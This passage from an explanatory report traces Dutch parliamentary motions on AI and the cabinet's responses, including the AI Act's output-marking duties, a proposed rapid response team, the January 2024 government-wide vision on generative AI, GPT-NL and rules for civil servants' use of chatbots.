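The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Under article 50, companies that provide systems for generating text, images, sound or video must ensure that software can read a mark in the output and detect that the output is artificial. The mark must be effective and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account the limitations of each type of content. The Act lists watermarks as one technique, alongside metadata (information stored with a file) and cryptographic methods. Tools that only help with standard editing are exempt.

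Organisations and professionals who use these systems must themselves disclose that any deepfake they publish is artificial. They must also disclose when text they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed the text and a person or organisation, such as a newspaper, takes editorial responsibility for it.

These duties apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving providers of generators already on the market until February 2027 to add the machine-readable mark. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states brought that deadline forward to 2 December 2026.

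The Act's marking rules are closer to what Dekker-Abdulaziz said in June than to what she asked for in her motion. Companies that make the generators now share the responsibility, as she had wanted, but they may choose a technique other than a watermark. Their duty applies whether or not the content draws on copyrighted sources. Separate provisions on copyright require providers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material. There is little reason to credit the Dutch motion with the marking rules. On 14 June, three weeks before Dekker-Abdulaziz tabled it, Van Huffelen told the committee that the proposed Act would make AI content recognisable. The European Parliament adopted its negotiating position the same day.

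### From a coordination centre to a rapid response team

Dekker-Abdulaziz had asked about an expertise centre in January, but the PVV tabled the first motion for a central body. In no. 996, tabled with Van Haga on 28 March, Van Weerdenburg asked the government to set up the AI coordination centre that the WRR had recommended. The centre was to bring policy departments, supervisors and executive agencies into regular contact so that they could learn from each other. It would also identify opportunities and risks and help draw up a broader agenda for legislation.

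Adriaansens told the Tweede Kamer that she supported the aim but was relying instead on Van Huffelen, the committee of senior officials, the new unit at the data protection authority and the Netherlands AI Coalition for coordination. She did not think it was the right time to add a centre, though she would watch whether the existing structure worked.

Van Weerdenburg answered that she had never asked for an extra organisation and that existing bodies could do the job, but she wanted someone to press the minister to act. Under the current arrangement the ministries themselves set the pace, which both the House and the WRR found too slow. Her objection was a good one, because Adriaansens had listed places where people could meet, but none of them had the task of pressing her to act. Adriaansens kept to her advice.

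On 4 April the House rejected the motion. According to the Tweede Kamer record, the four coalition parties and Forum for Democracy voted against it and every other group voted in favour. The supporters had 68 seats, so D66's 24 would have given the motion a majority. Dekker-Abdulaziz had spoken in the debate on 28 March without commenting on the proposal, and D66 gave no reason when it voted.

The cabinet resigned on 7 July, the day after the watermark vote, in a dispute over asylum policy. It stayed on as a caretaker cabinet, which leaves contested decisions to its successor. On 6 September, Van Huffelen wrote in the newspaper NRC that she would work on a "rapid response team" of experts from inside and outside the government.

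Dekker-Abdulaziz and Rajkowski took this up on 18 October in no. 1075, *Motie van de leden Dekker-Abdulaziz en Rajkowski* (Dekker-Abdulaziz and Rajkowski, 2023). They argue that the pace of digital change requires a government with knowledge and expertise. They cite the WRR's advice to set up an AI coordination centre with political backing, which Van Weerdenburg had also used in March, and add that the United States, Canada, Spain, France, Germany and Belgium have had a central advisory structure like this for some time. Their proposed team would track the newest technologies for the government, respond quickly and preferably look ahead. They ask the government to set up "such an independent team" by the first quarter of 2024, using existing working groups as much as possible.

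The rapid response team differs from the coordination centre in the PVV motion, though both motions rely on the WRR. The centre would have connected the parts of government already dealing with AI, while the team would advise the government on new technology. The October motion also sets a deadline and calls for independence, neither of which Van Weerdenburg had included. Both motions allow existing bodies to be used, so Adriaansens's objection to adding another applied about equally to both. Van Weerdenburg was still concerned about coordination, and in the same October debate she asked the House to declare that AI belonged in the portfolio of the minister or state secretary responsible for digitalisation.

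Dekker-Abdulaziz's motion overlapped with an existing one. The Tweede Kamer's *Digitaliserende overheid* (2023) records her saying that she had intended to ask for a rapid response team on AI, but that there was already a motion about it and she did not know what to do. She said that members sometimes worked separately but in parallel in these hectic times.

This may help explain why the cabinet, in a later list of motions, described no. 1075 as a request to investigate an advisory body, although the text asks the government to set up a team by a fixed date. Dekker-Abdulaziz and Rajkowski did not weaken the motion before the vote. An amended motion would have received a new number, as the vision motion did in April, but the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Digitaliserende overheid* (2023) shows that this one went to the vote as no. 1075, with a summary that still referred to setting up a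 rapid response team. The cabinet may have confused it with the other motion, or it may have described the request as it preferred to carry it out. The motion's presence on the cabinet's list suggests that the House adopted it.

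## The government-wide vision of January 2024 and what followed

The cabinet sent its vision on generative AI to the House on 18 January 2024, nine and a half months after the vote on motion no. 1003. By then, Dekker-Abdulaziz had been out of the House for six weeks. The cabinet was itself a caretaker, staying only until the parties elected in November 2023 had formed a new one.

In the covering letter, the Dutch government's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2024), Van Huffelen, Adriaansens and the education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, wrote that the vision carried out the motion by Dekker-Abdulaziz and Rajkowski.

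### How the cabinet made it

Work on the vision began in May 2023, a month after the vote. An annex to the Dutch government's *Overheidsbrede visie Generatieve AI* describes the process. Between June and November, officials held sessions with people from fields such as public administration, health care and employment to collect ideas and check whether the draft covered the right points. Separate meetings with the media, universities, hospitals and the police dealt with ethical dilemmas. The Netherlands AI Coalition helped organise sessions for residents, where officials wanted to explain the technology and hear how people thought it would affect their lives. A sounding board included the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, the trade union federation FNV and the employers' organisation VNO-NCW.

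The effect of all this is hard to judge. According to a footnote, the annex sets out the insights from the sessions, but the annex only describes the meetings and their purpose.

On 6 September 2023, cabinet members discussed generative AI at the Catshuis, the prime minister's official residence. They talked about how the Netherlands could present itself as a "responsible testing ground" and about military AI, the subject of an international summit the country had hosted that February. Van Huffelen's newspaper article about a rapid response team appeared the same day.

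The cabinet also commissioned a study from the Rathenau Institute, an independent body that examines the effects of technology on society. The institute was to identify opportunities and risks early, assess existing policy and list options for the government. Its report came out in December 2023, fulfilling a promise Van Huffelen had made to Van Weerdenburg in March. The institute warned that current and planned rules might not be adequate for generative AI. The cabinet accepted this possibility and wrote that its own list of actions would not be enough and that it would have to keep reviewing whether more was needed.

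### Four principles and six lines of action

The vision's four principles are that generative AI should be safe, be just, serve human wellbeing and autonomy, and contribute to sustainability and prosperity.

Under safety, the cabinet discusses misuse, accidents and slower damage to society, such as growing inequality. On accidents, it writes that nobody can predict when a model will behave undesirably, or verify that the goals people give it have been embedded correctly. This is the alignment problem, on which Dekker-Abdulaziz had requested research in March 2023. The cabinet wanted to argue internationally for audits of the most advanced models before their release and for rules on publishing model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training.

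The principle of justice covers discrimination, transparency, equal access and fair pay for the people who label training data. The cabinet also asks, without answering, whether the developer of the model, the maker of the application, the organisation that uses it or the individual user is responsible for harmful output.

On wellbeing, the cabinet encourages uses in medicine but warns that automated contact can make people lonelier. The fourth principle is mostly about productivity, staff shortages and fair competition, but in it the government also promises not to use generative AI if it does great damage to people and the planet. This would be hard to apply because, as the cabinet notes, there is no standard method for measuring the technology's effect on the climate. The cabinet was also careless with its figures, putting the cooling water for a conversation of 20 to 50 answers at 50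 milligrams, about a drop, and then equating this with a bottle of water.

The cabinet grouped its plans under six lines of action:

- working together, within the Netherlands and internationally;
- following all developments closely;
- shaping and applying laws;
- increasing knowledge and skills;
- innovating with generative AI;
- supervising and enforcing the rules.

### What was running, new or only an idea

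The tables under these headings list 27 actions that were already running and 32 new ones. About a third of the new ones were studies or explorations. The Dutch government said there was money for both groups, but not yet for possible measures it was still exploring. It would present the results of those explorations to the next cabinet, which might also have to decide whether to go ahead with the measures and how to pay for them.

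| Action | Status in January 2024 | Planned period |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NL, an open Dutch language model | Running | 2023–2026 |
| Guidance for civil servants | Running | 2023–2024 |
| Government validation team | New | From 2024 |
| Purchasing terms for generative AI | New | 2024–2025 |
| Research on watermarks and similar methods | New | 2024–2026 |
| Advisory body or rapid response team | Exploration | 2023–2024 |
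| Public test facility for AI | Exploration | 2024–2025 |

GPT-NL was the most concrete of these. Three non-profits were to build it: the research organisation TNO, the Netherlands Forensic Institute and SURF, which runs the national supercomputer. The government had promised €13.5 million in November 2023. The aim was a transparent model that respects the ownership of data and makes the country less dependent on commercial suppliers. Elsewhere in the vision, the cabinet says that the cost of computing power makes it almost impossible for Dutch organisations to join the leading developers. GPT-NL therefore makes more sense as an alternative for public services than as a competitor to ChatGPT.

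The validation team consisted of software engineers who would work with policymakers on practical tools, such as tests for bias. The government wanted to use the new purchasing terms to set an example as a buyer, for instance with conditions on the origin of training data. The test facility would be a safe public place to try out responsible AI, but the cabinet had only promised to look into it.

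### The vision beside her motions

Dekker-Abdulaziz had asked for a vision on the use, potential and risks of new AI products. The cabinet's vision covers the potential and the risks at length. It describes generative AI as a production tool, an interactive aid, a learning tool and a problem solver, and sets out the risks for individuals, markets, work and society. It often treats opportunities and risks as linked, with the outcome depending on how people develop and use the technology. This is reasonable as analysis, but it gives officials little help in deciding whether to go ahead with a particular system.

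The vision covers the government's own use of AI in less detail, although this was the main subject of the considerations in Dekker-Abdulaziz's motion. The cabinet planned pilots in public services, a monitor of public bodies' use of generative AI, and training for officials, but the practical guidance was still to come.

The cabinet called it unacceptable for generative AI to reinforce discrimination, for instance in recruitment, and supported repeated testing because models can get worse over time. It mostly deferred the issue of disinformation, saying it would consider in a separate letter in 2024 whether its existing policy needed to change. It also said it would encourage or carry out research into watermarks and cryptographic marks.

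The cabinet also drew up a list of the motions it considered wholly or partly settled, the Dutch government's *Overzicht moties en toezeggingen*. There are four:

- no. 1003, the request for the vision itself;
- no. 1002, the request for a list of harms and for talks with organisations about reducing the risks, on which the cabinet should have reported by the summer of 2023;
- a motion by Laurens Dassen of the pro-European party Volt, who wanted an analysis for each ministry of how the government's use of AI would affect jobs, policy and ways of working;
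- no. 1075, on the rapid response team.

At least two of the requests were only partly met. Dassen had requested an analysis by ministry, but the chapter on opportunities and risks is arranged by type of effect. The cabinet was still exploring the idea in motion no. 1075, though the motion's deadline was the end of March.

The list omits three of Dekker-Abdulaziz's other motions from 2023, on AI safety research, watermarks and a strategy for education. The vision does include continued investment in research on making models easier to interpret, the study of watermarks, and work on generative AI by the national education lab NOLAI. But the cabinet did not present any of this as a response to her motions.

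### Rules for the government's own use

In December 2023, a month before the vision, Van Huffelen sent the House a provisional position on the use of generative AI by central government. According to openresearch.amsterdam's *Kamerbrief over Voorlopig standpunt voor Rijksorganisaties bij het gebruik van generatieve AI*, a quick review found that officials were already experimenting with the technology. The government saw it as a possible remedy for staff shortages but worried about privacy and copyright. It proposed pilots and training, and would decide on a final position after gaining more experience.

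The Dutch government repeated the rules in the vision. Before using generative AI, an organisation had to assess the risks of that particular use to personal data and human rights, then submit the results to its chief information officer and data protection officer for advice. Stricter rules applied to tools the government had no contract for, such as the public version of ChatGPT. The cabinet wrote that these generally could not be shown to comply with privacy and copyright law. Central government organisations were therefore not allowed to use them where this risked breaking the law, unless both the supplier and the user could demonstrate that they complied.

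The cabinet insisted that this was "no categorical ban" and that it wanted to encourage experiments. But it came close to a ban for officials who wanted to try a free chatbot, because an individual user can hardly prove that an American company trained its model lawfully.

Van Huffelen's successor, Zsolt Szabó, replaced the provisional position in April 2025. The new position also applies to local and regional government, and its starting point is that public bodies may use generative AI if they do so responsibly and within the law. The government had promised in the earlier text to adopt a final position once there was more experience, and by 2025 public bodies had run pilots and the AI Act was in force. The new position changed the emphasis more than the law, since the 2023 rules already allowed contracted tools after a risk assessment.

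### The House's questions

The Digital Affairs committee sent its written questions about the vision on 16 February 2024. Van Huffelen answered on 27 June, five days before a new cabinet took office. The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2024) contains the questions and his answers.

GroenLinks-PvdA, the joint group of the green and labour parties, made the most fundamental criticism. It found the account of opportunities and risks extensive but saw no clear choice between them. It wanted the market strictly regulated before the opportunities were fully used. Van Huffelen referred to the AI Act, the human rights assessment for algorithms and a framework of rules for public bodies. These are real safeguards, but she did not say which should prevail when an opportunity and a risk conflict.

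The group also asked what the validation team could do to force developers to be transparent. Van Huffelen replied that the team had no such power. It builds tools and advises policymakers, while the data protection authority and the European AI Office handle enforcement. When the group called the passage on artificial general intelligence (AI that performs at or above human level across many fields) too vague, she pointed to plans to monitor developments and to the AI Act's requirements for the most powerful models.

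NSC, a new centrist party founded by Pieter Omtzigt, was worried that people could lose control of such systems. It wanted an international AI strategy based on risk, like the Dutch one for cyber security. Van Huffelen listed the summits and United Nations talks the country was taking part in. NSC also doubted the cabinet's suggestion that higher productivity would bring people more free time, calling it a "paper reality". Van Huffelen cited a historical study that found a long trend towards shorter working weeks, but conceded that productivity does not automatically improve people's lives and that dividing the gains is a political choice. She added that, because the population was ageing, the cabinet wanted people to work more hours where possible.

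D66, now without Dekker-Abdulaziz, asked for concrete results from the many AI labs, "apart from the partnerships themselves". Van Huffelen replied that five labs studying ethical, legal and social questions had started in early 2023 with more than 70 organisations. She described what one of them was investigating but did not name a result. Other labs were still being set up. D66 also wanted clearer encouragement of AI in health care and found little for start-ups in the six lines of action. For start-ups, Van Huffelen referred mainly to existing subsidies and investment funds.

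The government's position on copyright had shifted. In January 2023, Adriaansens had told Dekker-Abdulaziz that copyright simply applied, so using protected texts was not allowed. Van Huffelen now answered that training a model on protected work probably falls under the copyright exception for automated data analysis. When D66 asked whether the government could obtain more certainty, for instance from its own lawyers, she replied that only the Court of Justice of the European Union could settle the question.

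BBB, a party with rural roots, asked for the guidelines that civil servants actually used, collected from all the ministries. Van Huffelen did not send the collection. She pointed to the provisional position, said that several ministries were developing their own guidelines, and promised government-wide guidance after the summer. BBB also asked for a list of the pilots in public services and their results, but learned that the cabinet was still designing the pilot announced in the vision. GroenLinks-PvdA had been told that various pilots were under way across government. The cabinet would provide details in a progress report at the end of 2024, where it would also consider whether new measures were necessary.

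### GPT-NL, the advisory body and later motions

Van Huffelen told the Tweede Kamer that GPT-NL would be developed in 2024, with the first applications from 2025. The developers only began training the model in 2025, partly because they wanted to use data lawfully and with respect for its owners, which meant negotiating for material that commercial companies often copied. Dutch news publishers agreed that year to make their articles available. This comes closer to what Dekker-Abdulaziz wanted for news media than anything in the vision, although a model trained on licensed articles can still invent quotations.

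The advisory body made less progress. By June 2024, the deadline in motion no. 1075 had passed, and three ministries were still holding exploratory talks. Experts had told them that the body should be in constant dialogue with the government to keep its advice connected to policy. The ministries had not decided whether it would advise the cabinet or the government more broadly, or what powers it would have. If it advised on laws or policy, the law on official advisory bodies would apply. NSC asked why the plan was still at this stage. Van Huffelen referred the party to her answers to the VVD, which described the talks but did not explain the delay.

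A July 2023 motion by Rajkowski and Dekker-Abdulaziz had called for a ban on disruptive recommendation algorithms, but the cabinet had since declined to carry it out. The VVD wanted to put the motion to the new advisory body once it was in place. Van Huffelen thought this might be possible, depending on the form the body took.

In March 2025, a motion addressed AI models that run locally. An organisation that runs a model on its own computers does not have to send its data to an outside supplier, which reduces the dependence on a few American companies that the cabinet had described in the vision. In September 2025, almost two years after Dekker-Abdulaziz and Rajkowski had called for their team, members were still asking for an independent AI council in a motion. A motion of June 2026 on a public AI facility for schools combined two issues left open in January 2024. The cabinet had then only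 promised to explore a public facility, and it had not counted Dekker-Abdulaziz's motion as settled on education.
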